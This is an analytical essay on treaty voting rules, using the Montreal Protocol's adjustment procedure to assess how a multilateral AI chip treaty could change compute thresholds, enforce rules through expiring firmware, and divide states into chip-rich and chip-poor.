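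Governments seem wary of letting a majority bind a state that voted no, since the procedures in Bélanger and Morin's survey that could do so mostly covered minor matters. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule covers more significant matters, but it applies only to one kind of control on a published list of chemicals.

### Technical limits and political choices

A state might object that it agreed to let a majority update technical figures, but the majority is now deciding who should pay. Scientists can estimate how much ozone a timetable would save, but they can't use that estimate to determine how many extra years a poor country deserves or whether its factories should close before donors have promised money. Atmospheric models could not have settled the 2007 disputes over funding and baseline years.

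The power to adjust the cuts was political from the beginning. The 1987 text let the parties change their amount and timing, and any government could see that this meant distributing costs. The objection that the parties gradually turned a technical power into a political one has some force, but it gets the original bargain wrong. A state that accepted the text can't complain merely because the choices are political.

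An outvoted state has a better complaint if the majority reads the text too broadly. Suppose the parties used an adjustment to make every country admit foreign inspectors, on the theory that inspection is part of the "scope" of a limit. An outvoted state could plausibly argue that this was really an amendment. If it were right, the third premise would be false and the state would not be bound. But Article 2(9) doesn't name anyone to decide whether a measure is an adjustment or an amendment, so the majority initially judges the extent of its own power.

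An outvoted state might not find a court to correct the majority. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. According to Guzman, only a minority of UN members accept it in general terms, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. This weakens the argument that a state consented in advance to majority decisions when it joined the ozone treaty, because a limit on the majority's power protects the state less if the majority can interpret that limit.

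### Costly exit

A party can escape an adjustment only by leaving the whole ozone treaty, and the right to leave does little to justify the procedure if leaving would ruin the state. Leaving also doesn't protect a country from ozone loss, which affects it whether or not its government is a party.

On the other hand, a commitment that a state can drop without consequence is worth little to other states. Guzman describes how Canada, which had accepted the International Court's jurisdiction in general terms, adopted a law that let it board Spanish and Portuguese fishing vessels in international waters. Two days earlier, it had filed a new declaration excluding disputes over such boardings, withdrawing its consent just before it was likely to matter.

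So the fourth premise can't require that a state lose little by leaving. It can more reasonably require that the state lose only the benefits of membership and not be punished as well. Losing money from the Multilateral Fund clearly passes this test. The ban on trade with non-parties is harder to classify, because it keeps production from moving outside the treaty and also hurts the state that left.

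The bigger difficulty is that the right to leave protects some states more than others. A large economy that makes its own chemicals could manage outside the treaty, and its departure would hurt the other members, so they have to take its threats to leave seriously. Small importers have no such leverage, although they are the states that most need protection from a majority.

These objections weaken the argument from advance consent but do not defeat it. A state that helped to write the procedure, understood its limits and could leave without serious harm has a strong reason to accept the result when it loses a vote. A small importer that joined late also has some reason to, because it ratified the treaty, but that reason is probably not enough without other arguments.

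### A state that alone makes a chemical

Suppose a treaty with the Montreal Protocol's voting rule covers a chemical that only one member, party P, produces. P makes 1,000 tonnes a year, uses 100 and exports the other 900. Every other party votes to end production and use within five years, and P votes no.

The double majority does not protect P, because P is outvoted in whichever class it belongs to. The 1987 consumption test would not have protected it either. Consumption excludes exports, so P's weight would have been based on the 100 tonnes it used rather than the 1,000 it made.

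Most of P's loss doesn't depend on the power to bind a dissenter. Trade agreements aside, each of the other parties could stop buying the chemical without P's consent, and P would lose its exports. Only the 100 tonnes that P uses at home require a rule that binds P.

If the chemical destroys ozone, those 100 tonnes also harm people in other countries, who never agreed to the harm. Guzman gives the example of a river. Without an agreement or some other rule of international law against it, the upstream state is allowed to pollute the water, so the downstream state has to persuade or pay it to stop. Requiring P's consent would protect P from a rule it doesn't want but leave its neighbours with the pollution. Requiring consent also doesn't protect states outside an agreement. The members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, all agree to its practices, which harm most other states.

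In one version of the vote, the treaty's experts have found that the chemical does serious damage. In another, they have found that the damage is slight, and twenty of the parties voting yes have companies that hope to sell a substitute. P ratified the same treaty in both versions, the parties followed the same steps, and P can leave on the same terms. The advance-consent argument therefore applies equally to both, unless P can show that the second decision wasn't really based on the experts' findings. That would be difficult, since the experts did find some damage.

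Yet P has a much stronger complaint in the second version. The difference can't come from P's consent, so it must come from the reasons for the ban, how the parties reached the decision, or the results.

### Good results

Guzman objects to requiring consent mainly because of its results. Suppose ending the chemical would cost P $100 million a year, while the other parties would together gain $250 million after paying for substitutes. The world would be $150 million better off. Economists call this a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the winners gain more than the losers lose. It is not a Pareto improvement, which requires that nobody loses. If every state must consent, only Pareto improvements can pass, and many useful rules fail.

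In principle the winners could solve this by paying P, the loser. Any payment between $100 million and $250 million a year would leave both sides better off. But such deals become harder to reach as the number of states grows. Guzman points to trade negotiations, which began with 23 states after the Second World War. The WTO had 128 members when it opened in 1995 and 153 by the time he wrote, and the round of talks it launched in 2001 had produced no agreement.

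The voting rule also affects who gets the gains. If P has a veto, it can hold out for almost the whole $250 million. If the others can outvote it, they can offer nothing and P still has to comply. Guzman considers it an advantage of his approach that a state can no longer demand a payoff. That is an advantage when the state is exploiting its veto, but it looks less attractive when P is poor and bears the whole cost of a benefit to everyone else.

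Guzman answers two other defences of consent. The first is that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. He replies that states often break such rules, and that high compliance is worthless if the rules require no change in behaviour. Everyone would comply with a law requiring people to breathe oxygen, for example. The second defence is that rules made without consent lack legitimacy. He replies that few people would call a national parliament legitimate if every member had a veto, because a tiny group could then keep a bad law in force against everyone else's wishes.

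The argument from results has a gap, though, because a vote doesn't measure how much each state gains or loses. Suppose a proposal would benefit 150 states by $1 million each and cost 40 states $10 million each. It would win 79 percent of the vote and leave the world $250 million worse off. Guzman accepts that weaker consent requirements would let some harmful rules through. He argues that there is no reason to think the present system strikes the right balance. That may be true, but it doesn't show where the right balance is.

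Guzman has some sympathy for global democracy but thinks states won't surrender that much power, so he doesn't recommend majority voting as the general remedy. He would prefer international organisations to issue bolder non-binding guidance, and states to feel more pressure to follow it. The ozone procedure gives a majority more power than he proposes, but over a much narrower range of subjects.

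A consent requirement also has to be judged by what governments do when they can't get consent. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) finds that international law on competition, climate change and the financing of terrorism remains largely consensual, but that governments increasingly work around it through informal arrangements or by acting alone. In these settings, consent counts for less and powerful states often dominate.

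For P, the realistic alternative to losing a vote might therefore be a boycott organised by three or four large economies, with no meeting at which P could speak. Buchanan and Keohane likewise argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful ones inside an institution than outside it. This is a good reason for a weak state to accept majority voting if others would otherwise act without it, but a poor one if they would otherwise do nothing. Krisch's three areas don't show which is more common.

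One reply in the debate over Krisch's article, *Collective Decision Making in International Governance*, describes the standing conferences that now govern most major treaties as essentially "international legislatures" made up of states. It cites Jutta Brunnée's "COPing with Consent" (2002), an earlier study of lawmaking under environmental treaties. The Meeting of the Parties fits the description of a legislature when it adopts an adjustment. A national law applies even in districts whose representatives voted against it, so the comparison makes binding a dissenting state seem less strange.

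Voters in a country usually share a political community. Their press covers the same disputes, and they can reverse decisions at elections. Buchanan and Keohane argue that no global public of this kind exists, and that many of the states that would have to represent people in a world democracy are themselves undemocratic. The Meeting of the Parties doesn't gain a parliament's authority by being called a legislature.

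### Fair process and expert reasons

A fair process can reduce the risk that a majority will abuse its power. Guzman, borrowing from the legal scholar Thomas Franck, suggests that clear rules and proper procedure filter proposals by letting states see what a proposal means and object before it passes. The ozone treaty's six months' notice and its duty to seek consensus both give states that chance. In the second version of the vote on P's chemical, the twenty states with substitutes to sell would have to defend their proposal when P asked why such slight damage called for a complete ban.

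Buchanan and Keohane would go further and require institutions to give public reasons for their most controversial decisions, early enough for critics to respond. They suggest adapting the way national agencies publish draft rules and invite comments. The ozone parties negotiated the 2007 deal mostly behind closed doors, which can have advantages. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge research by David Stasavage suggesting that negotiators who bargain in public may posture for their audience and make a breakdown more likely. Parties could bargain in private and still publish their reasons before the final decision.

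It also matters to whom an institution is accountable. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. More accountability to those donors would do little for the people the Bank's decisions affect.

Expert evidence gives an outvoted state a reason to comply however many states voted against it. If that state's chemical is thinning the ozone layer, it ought to reduce its use whether the vote was 196 to 1 or 132 to 65. Expert evidence can also embarrass a majority that is mainly helping its own companies. But experts can't decide how states should share the costs, and a panel may be mistaken or include people with a stake in the answer.

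For this reason, Buchanan and Keohane emphasize the role of outsiders such as campaign groups and independent scientists. Each may know only a few facts about an institution, but its officials can't predict when someone will put the facts together, so they have reason to behave well. If an institution hides its data, the public will also suspect that something is wrong, just as a buyer would if a seller refused to let a mechanic inspect a used car.

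Buchanan and Keohane combine these considerations with three tests of legitimacy. An institution should not persist in serious injustice, it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and its conduct should match its stated procedures and goals. The better it does on these tests, the stronger its claim to make rules.

The test about injustice also means that a vote cannot justify violating the least disputed human rights, including those to physical security and the means of subsistence. If P's poorest people depended on the chemical to keep food from spoiling, and nobody would help them replace it, the other parties would have no right to impose an immediate ban, even by unanimous vote.

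### What separate majorities protect

Requiring separate majorities prevents either class from imposing a limit on the other, which addresses the common complaint that rich members run international institutions for their own benefit. It also gives an outvoted state a reason to comply that an overall majority can't. A developing country that loses the vote knows that more than half of the voting countries with the same deadlines and the same claim on the Fund accepted the new limit, which is some evidence that the majority did not design it to exploit developing countries.

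The evidence is good only if members of the class resemble each other in the way that matters to the decision. If every party votes and all the developed ones vote yes, as many as 65 developing parties can vote no and still lose. Those 65 might be the countries that use the chemical most, outvoted within their class by countries that hardly use it and have little to give up. Classes based on wealth and past consumption protect a country well in disputes between rich and poor, but not much in disputes between producers and importers or between hot countries and cold ones.

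P is the extreme case, because no broad class would give it a majority. A class of its own would protect it completely, but would also let one polluter block everyone else again. Compensation, a longer deadline or a temporary exemption would protect P's interests without giving it control over the result. The ozone treaty offers all three in some form, but a developed country has to pay for the change itself, as Russia had to in 2007.

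Separate majorities also count the votes of governments, which may represent their people badly. Guzman admits that a state's consent is evidence of benefit to its population only if the government pursues the population's interests. International law usually assumes that governments do so, because there is no practical way to check. A ruling family could trade its country's vote for a favour and leave refrigerator repairers to bear the cost, and the vote would still count towards the majority in its class. Democratic governments answer to their own voters, but Buchanan and Keohane warn that they tend to neglect the interests of people abroad.

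A dissenting government's complaint can also be weaker when that government represents its people poorly. P's government may have voted no because the president's brother owns the chemical factory, even though most of P's people would be better off with less skin cancer and a cheaper substitute. In that case, most of P's citizens might welcome the majority's decision to overrule their government.

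## Which AI chip rules could be changed by adjustment

A state that joins a treaty consents in advance only to the kinds of decision it could foresee when it joined, so a chip treaty would have to set out which changes its parties can make by vote and which need ratification.

The ozone treaty's division between adjustments and amendments carries over fairly well to chips. An adjustment could change the numbers in a rule that every party has already accepted, much as it can change the limit on a listed chemical. Creating a new power over chips, or covering hardware that the treaty had left out, would take an amendment. Some numbers are harder to classify, because a large enough change to them creates a new power or a ban.

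American export law is the closest thing in force to a chip treaty, and it lets one agency make both kinds of change in a single document.

### How US chip thresholds have moved

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which chips companies need a licence to export. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,840.

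In October 2022, BIS began to require licences to sell chips to China if they scored 4,800 or more for computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as a restricted chip but had slower connections. A year later BIS kept the licence requirement but dropped the connection speed test and changed the other parameters. It also told exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the limit, according to the trade bulletin *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

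The next two rules extended controls to new items. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside an AI chip's processor. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up worldwide chip licensing, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

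The control on weights covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but, according to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, exempted any model less powerful than the best one whose weights anyone could download. The threshold would therefore have risen without a new decision by BIS whenever someone released a better open model.

That never happened. On 13 May 2025, two days before the framework was due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (*BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*). BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes protests from industry and American allies before the announcement, and confusion afterwards about which parts of the framework still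 counted.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy on China. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, exporters may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as they have shipped to US customers. The rule took effect on the day of publication, without advance notice or public comment.

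The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely instead of buying. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

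None of the affected governments had a vote. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect, and BIS will decide what to do with the comments.

BIS issued these six rules in just over four years, while the ozone parties took 28 years to adopt adjustments at seven meetings. Leaving decisions to one government is faster, but it also meant that a worldwide licensing scheme collapsed within months of a change of president in one country.

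Only some of these changes resemble adjustments. The rules of October 2023 and January 2026 changed numbers, among other things. The others since 2022 extended controls to memory, model weights and remote access, and each of those steps would have needed an amendment under the ozone treaty's distinction between adjustments and amendments. If the parties to a chip treaty could vote only on numbers, they could not have made several of the changes that Washington considered urgent.

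### The draft treaty on superintelligence

One published proposal already divides chip rules in a similar way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Its technical governance team wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require states to report runs above 10²². Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

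Under Article XIV of the draft, the treaty's secretariat can change "specific definitions and implementation methods" if a majority of an Executive Council agrees. Changing the voting procedure or an article's purpose requires an amendment, which any party can block. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

*Article III* gives the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If they don't reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the training limit for every party, even if the United States and China both voted no. When delay would be dangerous, the head of the secretariat can immediately change the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size for 30 days.

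The draft is inconsistent about loosening the rules. Two-thirds of the council must agree before the secretariat can exempt a particular kind of large training run, such as one for medical technology. Yet a bare majority can raise the general threshold, which would allow the same run and many others. MIRI's commentary defends the strict amendment procedure as protection against pressure to relax thresholds, but the draft allows them to be relaxed without an amendment.

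MIRI has since rewritten these provisions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The council now starts with only two members, the United States and China. A technical body can still change definitions and methods, but either country can veto its decisions. Amendments require only the council's agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

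Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster and reflects which countries matter most to any AI agreement. For every other state, though, the distinction between technical changes and amendments has lost most of its value. A small country could have blocked an amendment under the first draft, but under the second it can only recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

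### Numbers the parties could vote on

A treaty with many voting members would need a firmer line. The table sorts six changes to a hypothetical chip treaty.

| Change | Route | Ozone parallel |
|---|---|---|
| States must report training runs above 10²² operations instead of 10²³ | Adjustment | A lower limit on a listed chemical |
| Monitoring starts at clusters of 8 H100s instead of 16 | Adjustment | A lower limit on a listed chemical |
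| Authorisations last two months instead of three | Adjustment | An earlier deadline |
| An authority gains the power to switch off particular chips | Amendment | Creating the Multilateral Fund |
| Chips must reveal their location | Amendment | The Kigali Amendment's new reporting duties |
| The treaty covers graphics cards for gaming | Amendment | Adding HFCs |

The reporting threshold is the clearest candidate for adjustment, because leaving it fixed would change which models the rule covers. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²³ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²² in three years, and a threshold of 10²³ would miss it. The parties would have to lower the threshold to keep receiving reports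 on equally capable models, and a state that accepted the duty to report could expect such reductions.

The permitted cluster size also needs to change over time. The limit is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. MIRI measures other chips in H100-equivalents, much as the ozone treaty weights chemicals by the damage they do. A chip with a TPP of 31,680 counts as two H100s, so eight of them reach the limit. As chips improve, smaller and eventually cheaper clusters will reach a fixed limit, and the parties might reasonably want to raise it.

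The connection speed in the definition of a cluster is more sensitive to adjust. Under MIRI's draft, chips in different places count as one cluster if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second. MIRI chose that figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. If the parties lowered it to one gigabit a second, chips in separate homes and offices could count as a single cluster. Requiring an amendment for that change would be safer, because it would affect people the original rule was meant to exclude.

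Changing how long an authorisation lasts resembles changing the "timing" of an ozone limit. A shorter period gets corrections onto chips sooner, but it gives whoever renews the authorisation more chances to refuse. If authorisations lasted a day, a refusal could stop a country's data centres within a day. The treaty could set a minimum of one month and let the parties adjust the period above that.

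### New powers and new kinds of chip

A power to disable chips remotely differs from a rule about how they are used. Aarne and Petrie distinguish general rulesets from "discretionary" mechanisms, such as an operating licence for each device, which an authority could use against particular users. A state might accept a limit on training but refuse to let foreign officials decide whether its computers run.

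Remote disabling would be easier to use against a single country than expiring firmware, although a supporter could argue that states which accept expiring firmware have already accepted the power to disable chips. Signers can disable chips by refusing to renew the firmware, but a refusal normally affects every chip that runs the same version, including the signers' own. If officials could switch off one country's chips, the other countries would lose nothing, so they would have less reason to hold back. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but only as an optional extra that is not part of their agreement.

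Location tracking needs an amendment because it sends new information abroad, possibly including the sites of military data centres. Once the parties have accepted tracking, they might change its required accuracy by adjustment, but only within limits. A check accurate to 150 kilometres shows roughly which region a chip is in, while one accurate to 100 metres could identify the building. The treaty should therefore state the greatest precision that the parties can require by vote.

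Chips are harder to list than chemicals, so adding a class of chips to a treaty is not quite like adding HFCs to the ozone treaty. A gas either is or is not HFC-23, but MIRI concedes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. If a treaty covered every chip with a TPP above 4,800, the parties could bring in many gaming cards without naming them by lowering that figure to 1,000.

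MIRI's first draft has this problem. It leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, which the conference of all parties revises. But it also lets a council majority change definitions, so it's unclear which body would decide. One solution would be to list the covered product types in the treaty and apply performance thresholds only within those types. Aarne and Petrie want enforcement features only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices. If the treaty listed product types, a majority could not extend the rules to laptops by changing a threshold.

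### When a new number amounts to a ban

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and the parties vote to lower the limit to 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, a model it released in January 2025. The vote changes only one digit of the treaty's text, but nobody could legally train even R1 again. Would the change bind a state that voted against it and whose companies depend on developing new models?

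The ozone precedent supports letting a majority cut a limit to zero by adjustment. The parties ended the production of CFCs that way, and zero counts as an "amount". Large cuts may also be the most urgent. If a training run produced a dangerous system, the parties could hardly wait two years for an amendment to be ratified before forbidding another like it.

The dissenting state can point out that the Montreal Protocol openly aims to eliminate the chemicals it lists, so every government could foresee a limit of zero. Governments joining a chip treaty meant to make large training runs safer would have no such warning. CFC users could also switch to other chemicals, while a company barred from training large models has no obvious substitute.

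The answer should therefore depend on the treaty's stated purpose. MIRI's agreement aims to halt progress towards superintelligence and starts with a limit of 10²⁴, so a state that joined it could not complain about a limit that low. If a treaty were instead meant to monitor AI development and keep it safe, a limit that low would defeat the treaty's purpose, and setting it should require an amendment.

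Governments would argue about purpose, however, and the ozone treaty names nobody to settle such disputes. A fixed floor on the training limit would be easier to apply. An AI chip treaty could let the parties lower the limit to 10²⁶ by adjustment and require an amendment to go lower. Restricting the size of each change would not be enough, because three tenfold cuts have the same effect as one thousandfold cut. The treaty would also need a ceiling, since raising the limit to 10³⁰ would in practice repeal it.

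With a floor, the parties could not quickly forbid runs of 10²⁵ operations if better algorithms made them dangerous. An emergency power like the one in MIRI's drafts would help for only 30 days. The parties could allow a longer emergency cut, perhaps for a year, that lapses unless enough states ratify it.

### How a chip would receive new rules

Once governments have agreed on a rule, it must be put into signed firmware. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all the "approvers" must sign every update. The approvers are major states or groups of states whose public keys the manufacturer stores in the chip. Each update includes an expiry date, which the chip tracks with an internal clock. If the owner has not installed a newer update by that date, the chip locks down. Aarne and Petrie use a three-month expiry period as their example, but suggest about one month for the earliest versions, when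 engineers are most likely to find faults.

With only this, a failed negotiation would shut down every governed chip in the world. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could also benefit from blocking an update. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some of the approvers keep the existing ruleset in force longer when the full group can't agree on a new one.

The number of signatures required for an extension matters a great deal. Take three approvers, A, B and C:

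- If one signature is enough, A can publicly agree to a stricter ruleset, then secretly extend the old one for chips in a hidden data centre.
- If two are needed, A and B can refuse together and make demands of C.
- If all three are needed, any one of them can threaten to shut everything down.

Aarne and Petrie suggest some remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove to inspectors which version they are running, although a government could claim that the chips in its hidden data centre had gone missing in transit. The approvers could also keep their signing keys inside devices that number every signature and block any that conflicts with an earlier one. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of these devices to further research.

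Another option is for a chip to revert on expiry to a restrictive baseline ruleset instead of locking. This ruleset would always allow small computations, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A state that rejected an adjustment might still run many ordinary AI services but could not develop leading models. Losing a vote would therefore do the state less harm, but Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

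The chips could help enforce the line between adjustments and amendments. Petrie and Aarne note that different kinds of update could need approval from different parties. For example, engineers could put the adjustable numbers in a separate file. A chip would accept a new version of that file if it had the signatures that follow an adjustment vote and each number was between its floor and ceiling. The chip would accept new code only if the code had the signatures that follow an amendment.

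A chip can check that a limit is no lower than 10²⁶, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise test for whether a rule disadvantages a particular state. Updates could also change the conditions for accepting later updates. Changing those conditions would have to require an amendment, because otherwise a majority could use an adjustment to remove the limits on its own power.

### Three-month firmware and a twelve-month procedure

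Suppose a chip treaty copied the ozone procedure's six months' notice and six months' delay, and used firmware that expired after three months. A proposal sent out on 1 January could go to a vote on 1 July and take effect the following January at the earliest. Firmware issued on the day of the proposal would expire on 1 April, and its replacements in July, October and January.

These timetables can be reconciled because short-lived firmware doesn't require new rules every three months. The approvers can sign the same rules again with a later expiry date and add any security fixes.

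Disagreement is the bigger problem, because expiring firmware stops working unless enough approvers act. A government could refuse a routine renewal to win a dispute about something else. Under the ozone treaty, a limit stays in force until the parties change it, so a deadlock preserves the existing rules. For a chip treaty to work the same way, it would have to make renewal the default unless the parties adopt a change. It could require approvers to sign renewals, or give its technical staff a key that can extend a ruleset but not change it.

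The parties could also shorten the procedure. The six months after the vote would be easier to cut than the six before it, because a data centre can install firmware much faster than a factory can switch to a new chemical. Before voting, governments would still need time to search the proposed code for hidden flaws and to learn which of their companies would break the new limit. Companies partway through a long training run might need a grace period. In November 2026, BIS gave data centres that already served the affected customers 90 days to obtain a licence, about as long as one ruleset lasts in Aarne and Petrie's example.

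## Dividing states into chip-rich and chip-poor

For votes on adjustments, the ozone treaty sorts its parties by development status and by how much CFC and halon they used per person. Negotiators of a chip treaty would need a different dividing line. "Chip-rich" could describe the states that make AI chips, the states where the chips run or the states whose companies own them, and these groups overlap only in part.

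In *人工智能计算主权*, a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask three questions about a country's AI computing: how much of it is on the country's territory, what nationality its owners are, and what nationality the chip vendors are. They find that a country can rank high on one measure and low on another, and that the most relevant measure depends on what a government wants to achieve. In a treaty that divides states into chip-rich and chip-poor, the choice of measure also determines who has a veto.

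### Who designs and makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the fastest ones. According to the think tank ORF Middle East (2026), TSMC has roughly two-thirds of the world market for making chips that other firms design, or more than 70 percent by some estimates. South Korea's Samsung is the only other manufacturer of comparable scale. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them.

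At most two states would count as chip-rich if the term required covering the whole supply chain. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* treats the United States and China as a "duopoly", the only states that can currently afford that much independence. China's place is doubtful if output also matters. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

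Under a looser test, far more states would count as chip-rich. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity. It records which elements a country's companies supply and which are mined, made or delivered on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of them on Swiss soil. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are supplied from Vietnam's territory, including chip assembly and testing. If one element were enough, both countries would be chip-rich, and Vietnam would rank above Switzerland if negotiators counted by territory but below it if they counted by company.

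A sensible middle course would be to include states whose refusal to cooperate would stop production elsewhere. The Netherlands and Taiwan would clearly qualify, but the Gulf states would not because many of them, according to Liu and Turobov, contribute only a few elements, often in one or two parts of the supply chain.

### Who hosts them

A government has the most direct legal power over buildings on its own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used this idea to divide the world by where AI computing is located. Their later census of nine large cloud companies found 132 groups of data centres with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training models, and the other nine had only chips for running them. Brazil was the only host country in South America, and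 South Africa was the only one in Africa.

This count, which gives the United States 26 groups, China 22 and the European Union 27, does not reflect the size of each group. Epoch AI instead tracks chips through customs records, which works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China made itself. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78 percent, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were slower models. China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

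The cutoff therefore matters as much as the measure. If a state needed training chips in a public cloud to count as chip-rich, 24 states would qualify. If it needed 5 percent of the world's computing power, only the United States and China would probably qualify, plus the European Union if it counted as one member. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5 percent.

Some hosts are growing fast. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026. India's government is offering foreign operators a tax holiday of up to 20 years, according to Haver Analytics, a data company. Developers may never finish some of these projects, but a list of hosts drawn up in 2026 could be out of date by 2030.

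Dividing by population, as the ozone treaty does, would change the grouping again. If the Emirates and India completed their announced projects, the Emirates would have about 450 watts of AI computing per resident and India about 3.5. China's present capacity is around 2.5 watts per resident. With a cutoff of 10 watts, the Emirates would be chip-rich, while India and China would be chip-poor. The ozone treaty similarly classes China as developing, although China's total is far larger than that of most developed countries.

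### Who owns or controls them

Ownership is the most concentrated of all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

China's figure leaves out smuggled chips. Including them would raise its holdings by about half, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that they make up about a third of the country's total. China's share is also higher, at 11.5 percent, when measured by electricity rather than calculations, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. A treaty that based voting weight on computing power might give a government an incentive to declare chips it had imported in breach of another country's export law.

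An ownership test would class most host countries as chip-poor. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 groups of data centres in the Oxford census. At most 26 of those 87 were in the United States, so at least 61 were abroad. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries hosted AI data centres run by domestic companies.

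Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, also included smaller operators in their data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by value, while domestic companies operated 11 percent by value. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value and stopped collecting data in 2024.

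Control is harder to assign than ownership because two governments can have legal claims on the same data centre. The host state can regulate what happens on its territory, and the operator's home state can regulate its companies abroad. According to *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026), Malaysia's infrastructure is exposed to both American and Chinese law because the country hosts data centres run by Amazon and Alibaba. A company's nationality is also weak evidence of who uses its chips or whether a government directs it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and that "Chinese" ownership does not mean ownership by the Chinese state.

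### Which states change class

The table applies the three lines to the states whose classification is most likely to cause trouble.

| State | Designs or makes | Hosts | Owns or controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rich | Rich | Rich |
| China | Rich in range, poor in output | Rich in total, poor per person | Rich, but with a small share |
| Taiwan | Rich | Borderline | Borderline |
| Netherlands | Rich | Rich only as part of the EU | Poor |
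| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Poor | Rich if they build what they have announced | Mostly poor |
| India | Mostly poor | Rich if it builds what it has announced | Borderline |

The "borderline" label reflects thin evidence. In places such as India and Taiwan, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, but that does not prove that local companies run them. Saudi Arabia has both American and Chinese operators, and the American ones account for more of the investment.

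Hosting seems the best starting point for votes on rules that chips enforce. A new ruleset changes what data centres on a state's territory may do, and inspectors can count chips in a building more easily than they can trace shareholders. But a test based only on hosting might group the Netherlands and Taiwan, without which the regime could not work, with dozens of states that have almost no chips. Negotiators could fix this by classing a state as chip-rich if it hosts a set amount of computing power or performs a production step that no other state can.

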